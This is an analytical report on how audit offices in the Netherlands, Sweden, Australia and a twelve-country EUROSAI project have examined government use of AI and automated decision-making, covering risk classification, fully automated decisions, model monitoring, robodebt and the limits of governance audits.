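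The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were still experiments and 141 had ended. The police used 23 and the Employee Insurance Agency, which pays unemployment benefits, used 10, but 88% of the organisations used three or fewer. About a third of the 433 systems affected citizens or businesses directly. These included models that select people or companies for extra checks, and one that predicts who will have no income when their unemployment benefit runs out.

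The count cannot be compared with those in the earlier studies, because the court now followed the EU AI Act's definition of AI, which covers systems that learn from data. This excluded decision trees that apply rules written by people. At least three of the four systems that took automated decisions in 2022, including the one for housing benefit, were such decision trees. The 2024 report also does not show how many systems decide cases and how many support officials.

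Organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 AI systems they were using had met expectations, sometimes because they had never set any goals. They thought 58% of the systems they had abandoned had performed as well as expected or better.

The court also asked whether organisations had assessed the risks of each system. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, organisations said they had assessed 132 (46%) and had not assessed 81. They did not know whether the other 74 had been assessed. Some explained that an experiment was too new to assess, but a third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk also had no assessment. The assessments ranged from full studies of the effects on human rights to quick checklists, and the auditors did not judge their quality.

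The public register contained only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%. The government had set it up after the childcare benefits scandal so that people could find out which algorithms it used. The 5% somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the government did not require organisations to register every experiment or every system with little impact. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, they would make up only 18% of them.

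### The incentive to classify systems as low risk

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories, and the court found that this gives organisations a reason to place their systems in a low-risk category. The act bans systems with an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems, such as those that assess access to benefits, must meet strict requirements on data quality, accuracy and transparency, and public bodies must assess the effects of these systems on fundamental rights before using them. Organisations that use limited-risk systems mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The act adds no obligations for minimal-risk systems, though other laws, such as the GDPR, still apply.

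An organisation that develops its own system also has to classify it, as was the case for 115 of the 287 systems in use or on trial. Suppose a benefits agency has built a model that selects claimants for investigation. Its staff can start using the model straight away if the agency labels it minimal-risk, but will have to spend months on documentation and tests if the label is high-risk. This gives the agency a reason to choose the lower label. Some organisations had already complained to the court that developers spent too much time on accountability.

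Organisations classified 155 of the 287 systems as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk. They had not classified the other 42. Three organisations that use AI to compare fingerprints placed their systems in three different categories. The court pointed out that this was not necessarily a mistake, because the category depends on what an organisation uses a system for. Many of the classifications were provisional.

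These figures are consistent with the incentive but do not prove that it influenced anyone. Most of the systems did internal work, such as searching documents, and may well carry little risk. The court inferred the incentive from the rules and did not report any organisation that had deliberately chosen too low a category. To test for an effect, auditors would have to reclassify a sample of systems and check whether most of the wrong categories were too low.

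The State Secretary for Digitalisation, Szabó, rejected the court's concern in January 2025, in written answers published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2025). He argued that all systems had to comply with the law and that a regulator could punish organisations for misclassifying them. Penalties could offset the incentive to misclassify, but only if organisations expect the regulator to notice. At the time, the government was still working out how to organise that supervision.

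Szabó also said that ministries had promised to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. An agency that labels its fraud model minimal-risk avoids the strict requirements and doesn't have to register the model under this promise, so the public may never learn that it exists.

### Dutch work in 2025 and 2026

A Senate committee sent Szabó further questions about the 2024 study in February 2025 and received answers in May, according to Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025). In its answers to the Tweede Kamer, the government said it left classification to each organisation and offered help through guidance, webinars and a consultation hour. In August 2025 the interior ministry issued version 1.1 of a briefing for senior managers on the act, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *AI Verordening Factsheet Bestuurders* (2025), which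 cites the court's study.

In its study of municipalities, *AVG onderzoek* (2025), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom called for the register to become compulsory and for municipalities to publish their impact assessments. The group argued that algorithms can seriously affect people even when they only support a decision, and did not accept that publication would reveal sensitive information.

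The court's next large digital study, published in January 2025, was about cloud computing. It found that the government had moved to cloud services without thoroughly considering the risks. The court's web page *ICT and open data* lists no later study devoted to AI. But such lists can understate the court's work, because it also examines algorithms in its yearly audits of ministries, as it did in 2023 and 2024 at the ministries of justice, social affairs, defence and infrastructure.

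In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors also reported on algorithms that the probation service uses to assess whether offenders are likely to reoffend. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) described them as full of errors. The probation service was not among the 70 organisations that the court had questioned in 2024.

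## The Swedish audit of decisions taken by computer

Sweden's audit office, Riksrevisionen, counted decisions instead of counting algorithms as the Dutch studies did. Its 2020 report on automated decision-making in central government, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen*, covers 13 agencies that made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Computers made 121 million of these (82%) without an official's involvement, all by applying fixed rules rather than AI.

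Nobody had a list of agencies that automated decisions, so the auditors picked about 70 agencies that handle many cases, read their annual reports and websites, and questioned the 20 that seemed most likely to automate decisions. Fourteen said they did, and 13 of those answered a survey. The auditors may have missed other agencies, and the totals are the agencies' own estimates. The auditors then studied three kinds of decision in detail: parental benefit, annual income tax for individuals, and learner's permits for drivers.

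### How a case moves through the system

All three processes follow the same pattern. An application arrives online, or staff scan a paper one. The computer collects further data and runs its programmed checks. If the case passes every check, the computer decides it. Otherwise it goes to an official, who either decides it or corrects the problem and returns it to the computer to decide. The shares below count only cases that no official handled.

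| Decision | Number in 2019 | Share fully automated | What sends a case to an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | Unclear insurance status, both parents claiming the same days, any possible refusal |
| Annual income tax | 6.7 million | 89.7% | Missing or inconsistent figures, written comments, selection for a risk check |
| Learner's permit | 353,000 | 56% | Some medical diagnoses, an entry in a police register, an unreadable paper form, any possible refusal |

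When a parent claims parental benefit, the Social Insurance Agency's computer checks whether they belong to the Swedish insurance system, what they earn, whether they are entitled to benefit for the child, and whether another benefit covers the same period. It can approve a claim but cannot refuse all or part of one. The automated share was 28% in 2014, the first year of automation, and later doubled.

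The Tax Agency pre-fills tax returns using figures from employers and banks, and its online form rejects returns with missing figures or wrong sums. Officials deal with the remaining errors and with returns selected on the basis of risk. The number selected depends partly on how many staff are available. The agency uses AI to sort taxpayers' written comments and send each to an official with the right expertise, but an official always checks the result. The 89.7% includes sole traders and was up from 86.9% in 2015.

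Applicants for a learner's permit send the Transport Agency a health declaration and an eyesight certificate. The computer also checks the police registers of convictions and suspected offences. Any case with an irregularity goes to an official, and some diagnoses count as irregularities even though they are no reason to refuse a permit. The computer approves simple applications on the day they are complete. It dismisses applications that stay incomplete, but does not refuse complete ones.

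### What the automated share measures

Auditors can count these decisions because the rules are fixed and each case leaves a record of how it was handled. The Tax Agency's files, for example, show which data the computer collected, which checks a return went through, where it stopped and what an official then did. But the agency did not regularly track the share of decisions taken by computer, and calculated it for three separate years at the auditors' request.

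The share of decisions taken by computer depends on how the auditors calculate it. Of the 148 million decisions, 137 million belonged to 112 processes that a computer could complete, and computers completed 88% of those decisions. Riksrevisionen also averaged the automated share across the processes, which gave 69%, and concluded from this that officials decide almost a third of all cases. But by its own totals, officials handled only 12% of the 137 million decisions. The average presumably gives a small process the same weight as income tax.

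A single percentage also doesn't show which decisions computers take. In 2019 computers took 56% of parental benefit decisions but none of the refusals. An official had therefore dealt with every claim the agency refused, but not necessarily with every claim it overpaid.

The count of automated decisions is much less informative when an official signs a system's recommendation. Riksrevisionen excluded decision support from its audit, so it treated such decisions as the official's. If the Social Insurance Agency made an official click a button before each automatic approval took effect, the automated share would fall from 56% to zero, although officials might judge no more claims than before. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, argue that employees often find it hard to reject a decision that a system proposes, so the distinction between decision support and automated decisions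 means little in practice. They do not measure this, which would require evidence such as override rates.

The auditors met this problem in their survey. The Council for Higher Education has an automated process that prepares decisions, but universities formally take them. The auditors still counted it as automated decision-making because they considered it equivalent to a process that decides. That was sensible, but it meant relying on their own judgement of who decides instead of the formal record.

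### Faster, cheaper and more uniform decisions

Riksrevisionen considered automation efficient if it made decisions faster without raising costs, or cheaper without slowing them down. The auditors used the agencies' figures on costs, staff and processing times, and held 38 interviews with 63 people.

The evidence was strongest for parental benefit. Administrative costs fell by 23% between 2013, the year before automation, and 2019, even though the number of decisions grew. The cost per decision fell from 269 to 197 kronor after automation. The share of parents who received a decision within 30 days rose from 88% in 2013 to 94% in 2014. It was still 94% in 2018–19, when computers decided about twice the share of claims, so the later automation does not seem to have improved this measure.

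In the other two processes, the auditors could not attribute savings to automation. The cost of handling individuals' tax returns halved between 2012 and 2019, but computers had been deciding returns since the 1980s. The Tax Agency had also moved resources to company returns and changed how it recorded costs. The Transport Agency had no comparable figures from before 2010, when regional authorities issued the permits.

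The auditors also assessed legal certainty, a Swedish principle that protects people against unjustified demands from the authorities. They asked whether the systems treated like cases alike, whether people could predict decisions, and whether agencies documented automated decisions as well as they documented manual ones. Fixed rules make decisions predictable if programmers have translated the law into code correctly. Documentation was weaker. When the Social Insurance Agency reviewed automated decisions on a related benefit, the files contained so little that it could not always tell whether the automated investigation was sufficient.

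Ten of the 13 agencies said automation had helped them treat people equally, and staff at the three agencies agreed. Every case goes through the same checks, and the same criteria determine which cases officials see, although a rule applied identically to everyone can still put one group at a disadvantage. Nobody had analysed the effect of automation on equal treatment, so the evidence consists of staff opinions and a plausible mechanism.

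Uniformity also restricted what officials could do. The Social Insurance Agency tells officials who receive a parental benefit claim to deal only with the problem the computer reports. If they suspect another error, they should leave it alone and trust the computer to send the claim back if necessary. This applies even to common errors that the computer does not check for. Some officials found it hard to trust the system and repeated its work. The auditors thought the instruction could lead to incorrect decisions. It also means that officials do not necessarily assess the whole claim in the 44% of cases that reach them.

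### Errors that agencies did not look for

All three agencies tested their software systematically, and none reported a programming error in the processes that the auditors studied. False information was a bigger problem, because a computer can apply the rules correctly to a wrong statement. The Social Insurance Agency knew that some parents claimed benefit for days when they were working. In 2016 it checked 1,000 random claims and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. Some errors were deliberate and others were mistakes. The sample included both automated decisions and decisions by officials, so it does not show whether computers or officials let more errors through.

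Six years after automating the benefit, the agency still had no permanent random or risk-based checks on it. It began checking another 10,000 randomly selected claims in September 2019 and planned to finish by April 2020, but was still working on them in October 2020. It also stopped including automated decisions in its regular sampling of payments after June 2020. It planned to replace this sampling with targeted checks but had not introduced them by October.

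The Tax Agency sampled returns to estimate how much tax it failed to collect, but left out returns that taxpayers approved without changes, all of which the computer decides. Officials also skipped some of the risk checks the system assigned them, and the agency's own analysts questioned whether its checks were credible. The figures are confidential. The Transport Agency stopped sampling fully automated permits in 2018 because it had never found an error that way, and now investigates when someone suspects a mistake.

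Twelve of the 13 agencies surveyed had discovered incorrect automated decisions. The agencies learned of these errors almost as often from the public or from officials as from their own follow-up. Complaints are a poor way to find overpayments, since people who receive too much money have little reason to report it.

The auditors found good results and weak control in the same systems, partly because agencies already record costs and, to some extent, processing times, but discover a wrong approval only if someone checks it. Checking takes staff time, which automation is meant to save. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the English summary of the audit, calls the follow-up of automated decisions "far too limited" and warns that agencies may have given manual checks too low a priority.

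### Who is responsible when no official handles the case

At the Social Insurance Agency and the Transport Agency, the head of the department was responsible for decisions, whether a computer or an official took them. The Tax Agency's internal rules did not assign responsibility for automated decisions to anyone below the director-general. The agency concluded that the director-general was formally responsible for them, about six million tax decisions a year. Staff knew their own tasks, but nobody had overall responsibility for the process.

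If the Tax Agency reconsiders a person's tax, regulations require the new decision to state who took it, so the taxpayer can identify a responsible official. Agency staff told the auditors that this rule prevented them from automating more.

### The recommendations and the reply

Riksrevisionen recommended that all three agencies check whether their automated decisions were correct. It also recommended that the Social Insurance Agency continue its work on risk-based checks and clearer records, and that the Tax Agency review its manual checks, track their results and settle who is responsible for automated decisions. The auditors wanted the government to commission guidance from the Agency for Digital Government.

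The auditors advised the Transport Agency to consider automating more permit decisions, which is an odd recommendation for an agency that had stopped sampling its automated decisions. They noted that the agency believed a 2018 law allowed computers to refuse permits but had not used this power. If the agency followed the advice by automating refusals, applicants could no longer be sure that an official would handle their case before the agency turned them down.

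The government replied in February 2021, according to *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2021), a report by parliament's Constitution Committee (Konstitutionsutskottet). It declined to commission the guidance, saying the Agency for Digital Government could judge for itself what support to offer. The government also said that the three agencies were already working on most of the problems with checks, follow-up and records, and that it would discuss the recommendations with them as part of its normal oversight. It then considered the matter closed. The committee stressed that automated decisions must be lawful and correct, but proposed no further action.

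### Later evidence on discrimination

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined unequal treatment more directly. It reviewed agencies' efforts to prevent discrimination in decisions about individuals, but did not focus on automation. The auditors looked at seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency, and concluded that the state's efforts were ineffective. Agencies responded to complaints but seldom analysed the risks in their own work, so they could not tell whether their preventive measures were adequate. The Equality Ombudsman, which enforces discrimination law, had run projects on risks such as those from AI, but the auditors saw no clear effect on the agencies.

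Riksrevisionen's full report, *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), explains that the auditors did not examine individual cases or test whether discrimination occurred. They suggested that agencies could compare outcomes for people with origins in different countries and look for legitimate reasons for any differences. Some agencies had tried statistical analysis, but many were unsure what data protection rules allowed. Comparing outcomes in this way could test the 2020 claim that automation had made treatment more equal.

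Journalists and the data protection authority investigated a machine learning model that the Social Insurance Agency used to flag people for benefit fraud investigations. The agency has since stopped using it, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In 2020 the agency had assured the auditors that its risk profiles for benefits other than parental benefit identified risky situations and did not sort people by personal characteristics. The auditors reported this claim without testing it, and recommended that the agency introduce risk profiles for parental benefit too. A count of automated decisions would not include a model like this, because it is only used to select people for investigation.

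## The Australian audit of AI at the tax office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) began with how an agency manages its AI, whereas Sweden's auditors began by counting the decisions that computers took. In February 2025 the ANAO reported on the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), which uses AI models mainly to estimate the risk that taxpayers are breaking the rules. The auditors found large gaps in the ATO's policies, checks and records. They also learned some of what the models do before an official sees a case, but they did not establish whether the models' scores, or the decisions that followed, were right.

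### Three criteria and one rating

The ANAO asked whether the ATO had effective arrangements to support its adoption of AI. Its three criteria were whether the ATO governed this adoption effectively, whether it had effective arrangements to design, develop and deploy models, and whether it monitored, evaluated and reported on its use of AI. The auditors read records and emails, met officials and outsiders, walked through systems, analysed selected models and considered contributions from the public. They drew on the GAO framework and the European catalogue, among other sources. The audit cost about A$893,000.

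In May 2024 the ATO had 43 models in use that it had built itself. The auditors examined the 14 it had launched since July 2023 and, separately, a group of models for work-related expense claims. Ten of the 14 assess tax agents, who prepare returns for other people. They do this, for example, by comparing the rental expenses that different agents' clients claim. The ATO uses the other four to look for risks such as small businesses leaving income out of their returns.

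The Australian National Audit Office rated the tax office's arrangements for AI "partly effective" on each criterion and overall. The tax office's work was uneven across the 14 recent models.

| What the auditors looked for | Models that had it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Clearly defined business problem | 12 |
| Completed data ethics assessment | 10 |
| Evidence of legal analysis | 11 |
| Evidence that developers assessed bias and fairness | 0 |
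| Approval from the business area before launch | 14 |
| Technical measures of performance | 1 |
| Monitoring of the model's effect on results | 0 |
| Specific training materials for users | 1 |

Every model had business approval, but the ATO could not show that future users had tested any of them, or that it had set a level of performance the models had to reach before launch. Quality checklists recorded all 33 design documents for the 14 models as reviewed and accepted, but the auditors found no evidence of approval for 15 of them. The ATO replied that staff might have recorded updates elsewhere.

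The auditors found no evidence of structured, regular monitoring of the ATO's models in production. All 14 recent models had been running for less than a year when the auditors assessed them, which partly explains why few had been evaluated. But the ATO had no process for checking whether a model was becoming less accurate, and no defined approach to deciding when to retrain or retire one. It planned to have monitoring in place across the organisation by December 2026.

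### The missing ethics assessments

Since January 2022 the ATO has required staff to assess the ethical risks of new or significantly changed uses of data, including AI. By August 2024 it had not completed a data ethics assessment for 32 of its 43 models (74%).

This figure includes older models that the ATO thought were exempt. The ATO had introduced 22 models since the rule began and considered that two older ones had changed significantly, so by its reading 24 models needed an assessment. Of these, 14 (58%) lacked one. The ANAO auditors thought this reading was too narrow because the ATO's guidance counted updates to a model or its data as significant changes.

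A single assessment covered ten of the 11 models that had one, and it was a preliminary check that concluded a full assessment was unnecessary. The ATO created a panel in November 2021 to consider difficult ethical questions, but it had not met by April 2024.

### What the models do without an official

The ATO told parliament that "decision making that impacts clients is always made by a human". It also told ANAO that none of the 43 models made fully automated decisions, but that 13 took fully automated actions. Eleven of these sent "nudges", messages meant to influence what a taxpayer does. Seven selected cases for compliance action. Others sent text messages, or stopped people from using self-service so they had to phone the ATO.

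The accuracy of the ATO's statement to parliament depends on what counts as a decision. When a model selects a taxpayer for review, an official may later judge the claim, but no official chose to open the case. A model's output can also stop a taxpayer from using self-service, which does not refuse a claim but may mean an hour on the telephone. The ATO's figures do not show how many taxpayers these actions affect.

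The ATO's list of models did not record how automated each one was, so the auditors had to ask. The list was also incomplete. In September 2024 the ATO told the auditors that it used AI only in its own models, eight approved generative tools, and some other applications such as a virtual assistant and call centre systems. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. In January 2025 it added that it was using commercial software containing AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data.

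ANAO advises all agencies to keep a central inventory of AI systems and suggests including each system's role in decision-making. The US inventories have no such field. An agency would also need to keep that entry up to date. In their submission *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) report that many government systems they studied could technically run without an official. An agency could therefore automate a process without buying or changing anything, and even its senior managers might not notice.

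### A claim for work expenses

Australians can deduct work expenses that their employers have not reimbursed from their taxable income. The ATO estimated that incorrect claims of this kind cost A$3.6 billion in 2021–22, or 35% of the tax it failed to collect from individuals not in business. It had too few staff to audit many claims, so in July 2020 it began a project to predict which ones were wrong.

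Suppose a nurse who drives between several hospitals claims unusually high car expenses. While she fills in her return online, the ATO's real-time analytics compare her claim with those of similar taxpayers. If it falls outside the expected range, a message appears on her screen without any official being involved. The method assumes that a group's average behaviour is compliant, so a nurse with unusual but genuine costs may see the same message as one who invented them. If the message worries her into lowering a correct claim, no official will review the amount she gave up.

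After she submits the return, a second model, in use since August 2021, estimates the risk that her claims break the rules. It scores each claim separately and all her claims together, and the ATO uses the scores to select cases for review. An officer then examines the evidence she provides and decides whether to adjust her claims.

The ATO was developing two other tools for this stage. The first judges whether a claim fits the taxpayer's occupation. Two officers had reviewed its output to give feedback, but the ATO had not used it to decide cases. The second picks out relevant information in receipts and other documents, and was still being piloted. A draft evaluation of the 2022 tax season found that this second tool did not significantly reduce processing times.

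The auditors followed these models from design to use. They found that, at the design stage, the ATO had defined the problem and business staff had helped data scientists choose what information the risk model should consider, but legal and ethical checks came late. The ATO completed a properly approved privacy check about 11 months after the risk model's launch, and concluded that no fuller assessment was needed because the project was business as usual. In December 2023 and February 2024, the team responsible for data ethics asked the data scientists about progress on an assessment and got no reply. The ATO completed a data ethics assessment in December 2024.

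In reviewing the risk model's development, the auditors found that the ATO had examined two possible biases. One was whether the model selected people who prepare their own returns more often than people who use an agent. The analysis did not conclude whether this was a problem. The other was that officers audited more men than women. The ATO attributed this to men claiming larger amounts and decided that the model was not inherently biased. That explanation is plausible, but comparing selection rates for men and women with similar claims would help test it.

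For the models in use, the ATO reported "strike rates", the share of closed cases in which an officer adjusted at least one claim. In July 2024 the rate was 97.86% for the main risk model and 99.60% for a model aimed at high-risk people who prepare their own returns. An officer who closes a case without adjusting any claim has, in effect, disagreed with the model. This happened in about 2% of closed cases for the first model and 0.4% for the second, which is the closest the audit comes to an override rate.

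The model may be very good at finding incorrect claims. But officers who know that a case is high-risk may also look harder for something to adjust, and some taxpayers may lose a genuine deduction because they cannot find a receipt. ANAO does not report any check of closed cases that would separate these explanations. The strike rate also leaves out incorrect claims that the model did not select. In tests on data from 2015 to 2020, the model's selections were correct 19 percentage points more often than the previous method's. However, the ATO's regular reports did not compare results from before and after the launch, so they did not show how much the model had improved on earlier practice.

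### The seven recommendations

ANAO made seven recommendations, and the ATO agreed to all of them:

1. Bring the way it carries out its automation and AI strategy into line with its rules for the whole organisation.
2. Define who is accountable for AI, down to individual models and systems.
3. Review the risk that it misuses data and analytics, and update its controls to cover AI.
4. Complete the missing ethics assessments, monitor compliance with the ethics framework, and set requirements for making AI reproducible and auditable.
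5. Introduce policies and procedures for designing, developing, deploying and checking models.
6. Measure whether the strategy is working.
7. Keep records that support transparency and accountability.

The last recommendation responded to gaps that ANAO found throughout the audit. In 2022, for example, the ATO's internal auditors reported that they had identified weaknesses in how it governed AI and given advice on them. When ANAO asked for this advice, the ATO could not find it.

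The auditors did not specifically ask the ATO in any of their seven recommendations to measure how often a model is wrong or how often officers reject its output. They did suggest that the ATO monitor each model's results and unintended effects, but they classed this as an "opportunity for improvement", not a numbered recommendation.

### Governance first, testing later

In the foreword, the Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, explained that ANAO would focus on how agencies govern AI while it built the ability to audit the tools themselves, which would require investment in knowledge, methods and skills. She presented governance audits as a first step towards giving parliament transparency and accountability in a new area of administration. The ATO was the first agency audited in this way because it uses technology extensively.

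It makes sense to examine governance before testing models. An office can review policies, approvals and responsibilities with skills it already has, and a weakness in them may affect all 43 models, whereas a technical test covers one model at a time. Testing also depends on records that good governance produces. The ATO had not documented why it gave certain factors their weights in two of the work expense tools, or which versions of outside software it had used to develop one of them. An auditor might be able to reproduce a result from these tools but not explain it.

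A governance audit can also find conditions that make errors more likely. The auditors saw ATO staff review their own changes to a model's code. Agencies may also start to improve before the report appears. During the audit, the ATO set up an AI governance team and a new committee, and completed the overdue assessment of its work expense models. ANAO does not claim that the audit caused these changes.

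A drawback of this order is that a rating of arrangements is weak evidence about outcomes. Suppose the ATO had a fully documented model that wrongly flagged a third of nurses and an undocumented model that was almost always right. The first would probably do better on this audit's criteria. Likewise, the audit found that the ATO could not show it had assessed 14 models for bias, but this does not establish whether any of them is biased. Even if the ATO carried out all seven recommendations, it could still send officers the wrong cases.

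The tax office is also using the models on taxpayers while the auditors prepare. It has compared expense claims in real time since 2016, and McLiesh gave no date for the first technical audit.

### AI use and AI policies across government

ANAO's yearly financial audits cover far more agencies in less depth. By 30 June 2024, 56 Australian government bodies had told ANAO that they used AI, up from 27 a year earlier. Most used it for research and development, running IT systems, or data and reporting. Thirty-six of the 56 (64%) had internal policies on using AI, compared with 44% the year before. But the number without one also rose, from about 15 to 20, because more bodies had adopted AI. Only 15 (27%) had a policy on how to check that their AI worked as it should.

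Since February 2025, most central government bodies that use AI have had to publish a statement about it. ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2026), which covers 27 of the largest bodies, found that those required to publish a statement had done so. But the statements varied so much in detail that they did not give the public a clear and consistent account of how the bodies used AI.

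Financial auditors also test the IT general controls that AI systems depend on. Across government, 45% of the problems ANAO reported for 2024–25 concerned IT controls. The ATO had a serious weakness in how staff approved system changes, but this had improved enough for the auditors to replace one significant finding with two moderate ones. By June 2026, one moderate finding on these controls remained.

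### Robodebt and the question of legality

An automated system that did not use AI had already done great harm in Australia. In the second half of the 2010s, under the robodebt scheme, the government used annual income figures from the tax office to look for welfare overpayments. It spread each person's annual income evenly across the year, compared the result with what they had reported, and raised debts for the difference. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost the job, went on benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which the student earned nothing, so the system would wrongly calculate a debt. Entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average did not prove that they owed anything, and the debts based on it were unlawful.

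Weatherall and colleagues use robodebt to argue that the distinction between AI and other automation matters little, since both can affect people's rights in similar ways. The ATO's definition of AI would not cover a calculation like robodebt's.

A governance audit could also miss the scheme's central fault, because a department might have a project plan, a responsible executive and a careful forecast of savings for a calculation that the law does not permit. To find it, auditors would have to ask what legal authority the department had for treating an average as proof of a debt, and then recalculate some debts from people's payslips.

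ANAO asked whether ATO officials had considered legality. In December 2024, more than three years after launching the risk model for work expenses, the ATO concluded that the law permitted all aspects of its work expense models. It had not sought legal advice about them. The auditors recorded this but did not say whether they considered the models lawful.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, investigated robodebt and recommended that the government set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government replied in November 2023 that it would ensure "appropriate oversight" of automation in services.

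Financial auditors have since examined the legality of welfare payments more directly. In 2023–24 they reported that the Department of Social Services was unlawfully dividing people's income between payment periods, which risked incorrect payments and inaccurate debts. Parliament later changed the law. ANAO reported in June 2026 that some advance welfare payments were automated even though the legislation did not allow it. The department was tracking 93 cases in which it might not be complying with the law.

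The auditors' authority here comes partly from section 83 of the Australian constitution, which lets the government spend money only as parliament has authorised. Incorrect benefit payments of any size can breach it, whereas British auditors may treat hundreds of millions of pounds in wrong payments as immaterial to a department's accounts. Because section 83 applies to money the government pays out, it is less obviously useful against a scheme like robodebt, which wrongly demanded money from people.

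### The audit of Centrelink

Services Australia runs Centrelink, the welfare payments service. ANAO's plans for 2026–27 list the integrity and lawfulness of decisions among the agency's main risks and cite the royal commission's findings. Services Australia may also have growing reason to automate, because its funding is due to fall by A$1.4 billion, or 23%, by 2029–30 as temporary budget measures end.

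ANAO's *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making* is an audit of how effectively Services Australia manages automated decision-making at Centrelink. The proposed criteria are whether the agency has effective oversight and risk management for automated decisions, whether it is automating decisions effectively in selected initiatives, and whether these decisions are transparent and subject to suitable quality assurance. In mid-2026 the auditors were still collecting evidence and had no findings to report. They expected to accept contributions from the public until 26 July.

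This audit could examine individual decisions more closely than the ATO audit did. It covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI, so it can include fixed rules like those behind robodebt. To judge quality assurance, the auditors could sample claims decided by computer and check whether the agency's own reviews had caught the errors. The three criteria don't include legality by name, though it could come under oversight and risk management. They also don't mention decisions that an official approves on a system's recommendation, so these may fall outside the audit.

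## The twelve-country audit of readiness for AI

The audits described so far each covered one government. For the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) of EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices, twelve offices put the same questions to their own governments and combined the answers. The answers show that many governments lack the staff, budgets and measurements they need to manage AI. They show little about who decides cases, because none of the 92 shared questions covers the part officials keep in decisions, though some of the national teams learned a little more about it.

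### How a parallel audit works

In a parallel audit, several offices agree on a set of questions, and each examines its own government under its own legal powers, so no government has to open its files to foreign auditors. One office then assembles the results. Each office can also publish a national report.

Israel's State Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, who was also EUROSAI's president, led this audit. The other offices were those of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. They voted on topics through an online form, developed the nine winning topics into questions by June 2024, and began audit work in July. The first national findings arrived that December and the last in October 2025. The project ran from May 2024 to December 2025, and the State Comptroller of Israel (2026) announced the combined report on 30 March.

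National strategy and regulation have 19 questions each. Government projects and digital maturity, which mostly concerns how well ministries share data, have 12 each. Staff and skills have eight, budgets and infrastructure have seven each, information security has five, and software that processes human language has three. Each answer is a yes or no, a number, or a description. The coordinators grouped the descriptions under common headings so that they could count them.

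### What the governments reported

EUROSAI gives most results as percentages of the countries that answered. They convert to these counts:

| Finding | Countries reporting it | Countries that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budget for AI | 5 | 11 |
| Published guidelines on AI | 5 | 10 |
| Bias audit required before a public system's launch | 2 | 9 |
| Mandatory cybersecurity rules and training for AI project staff | 3 | 10 |
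| Use of outside suppliers for cloud and computing | 11 | 11 |
| National survey of AI use across government | 5 | 10 |
| Shortage of AI experts in industry | 9 | 9 |
| Productivity gains from AI, at least in part | 8 | 9 |

In countries without a separate AI budget, the money is spread across ministries' budgets, general digital programmes and EU grants, so the total is hard to work out. Where countries broke down their spending, computing power often took the largest share, and regulation and governance received little.

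All the countries that answered had a body responsible for AI rules, but only half had published guidelines. In the other half, an official may know which ministry is in charge of AI but not what a caseworker is allowed to do with it.

Governments depend on outside suppliers for software as well as computing. Of nine countries that described how they develop language models, five relied on an outside provider, three combined government and outside work, and one did everything itself. Hiring more specialists would reduce this dependence, but 11 of the 12 countries named a lack of skilled people as a barrier to using AI in government. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) also highlights the shortage of specialists and unresolved security problems.

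Only six countries described how they measure whether an AI project works. Five of them tracked productivity, workload or use of resources, and three tracked how much people used the system. Two measured accuracy, two the quality or speed of service, and one security. EUROSAI recommends a more balanced set of measures.

EUROSAI groups the automation rate with error rates as a sign of how well a model performs. Its list of measures does not include the override rate. If a benefits office let its system settle more claims without a caseworker, its automation rate and productivity would both rise, and the project would look more successful even if the decisions were poor.

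The reported productivity gains are also weak evidence. EUROSAI asked for the percentage increase in productivity but reports no figure, and only 44% of the countries that answered had any way of evaluating their AI projects. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), which summarises the same project, reports that AI has not yet brought significant benefits in service quality, speed of decisions or costs. Both accounts could be true if AI saves time on some tasks but too little to affect a whole service.

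### How far the answers can be compared

Some offices could not get an answer to every question, and the number of responses ranges from 12 on barriers to AI to five on how countries divide their AI budgets. The executive summary states that every country reported a shortage of AI experts, but only nine answered that question. The other three may have enough experts or may have no information about them. EUROSAI also gives no figures for several questions that asked for them, such as the average cost of a project and how many projects had been formally assessed for ethical risks.

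Some of the totals need careful reading. One chart shows 58% of countries, or seven of the 12, with a dedicated AI strategy, but according to the text, six had an approved strategy and Albania was still drafting one.

Countries also disagreed about what counts as AI. EUROSAI adopted the OECD's definition, but the national teams worked with whatever records their governments kept. Estonia's justice and digital ministry listed more than 130 AI systems. Specialists told the Estonian auditors that several of these could not learn from data and so were not AI. Latvia's auditors found that their government had no common understanding of the term. Comparing the number of AI systems in these two countries would therefore mean little.

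The national audits also differ in date and subject. Israel's auditors finished theirs in March 2024, before the group first met. One of the two French reports in the appendix dates from April 2023 and covers research strategy, so it has little information on how ministries use AI. Switzerland's audit covers the federal administration but not the cantons. Only seven of the 12 countries have a national report or summary in the appendix, so readers cannot trace the other five countries' answers to an audit.

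EUROSAI explains how the coordinators grouped the answers but does not say whether anyone checked them against agencies' records. The counts, like the lists Dutch ministries supplied in 2021, are best read as what governments told their auditors.

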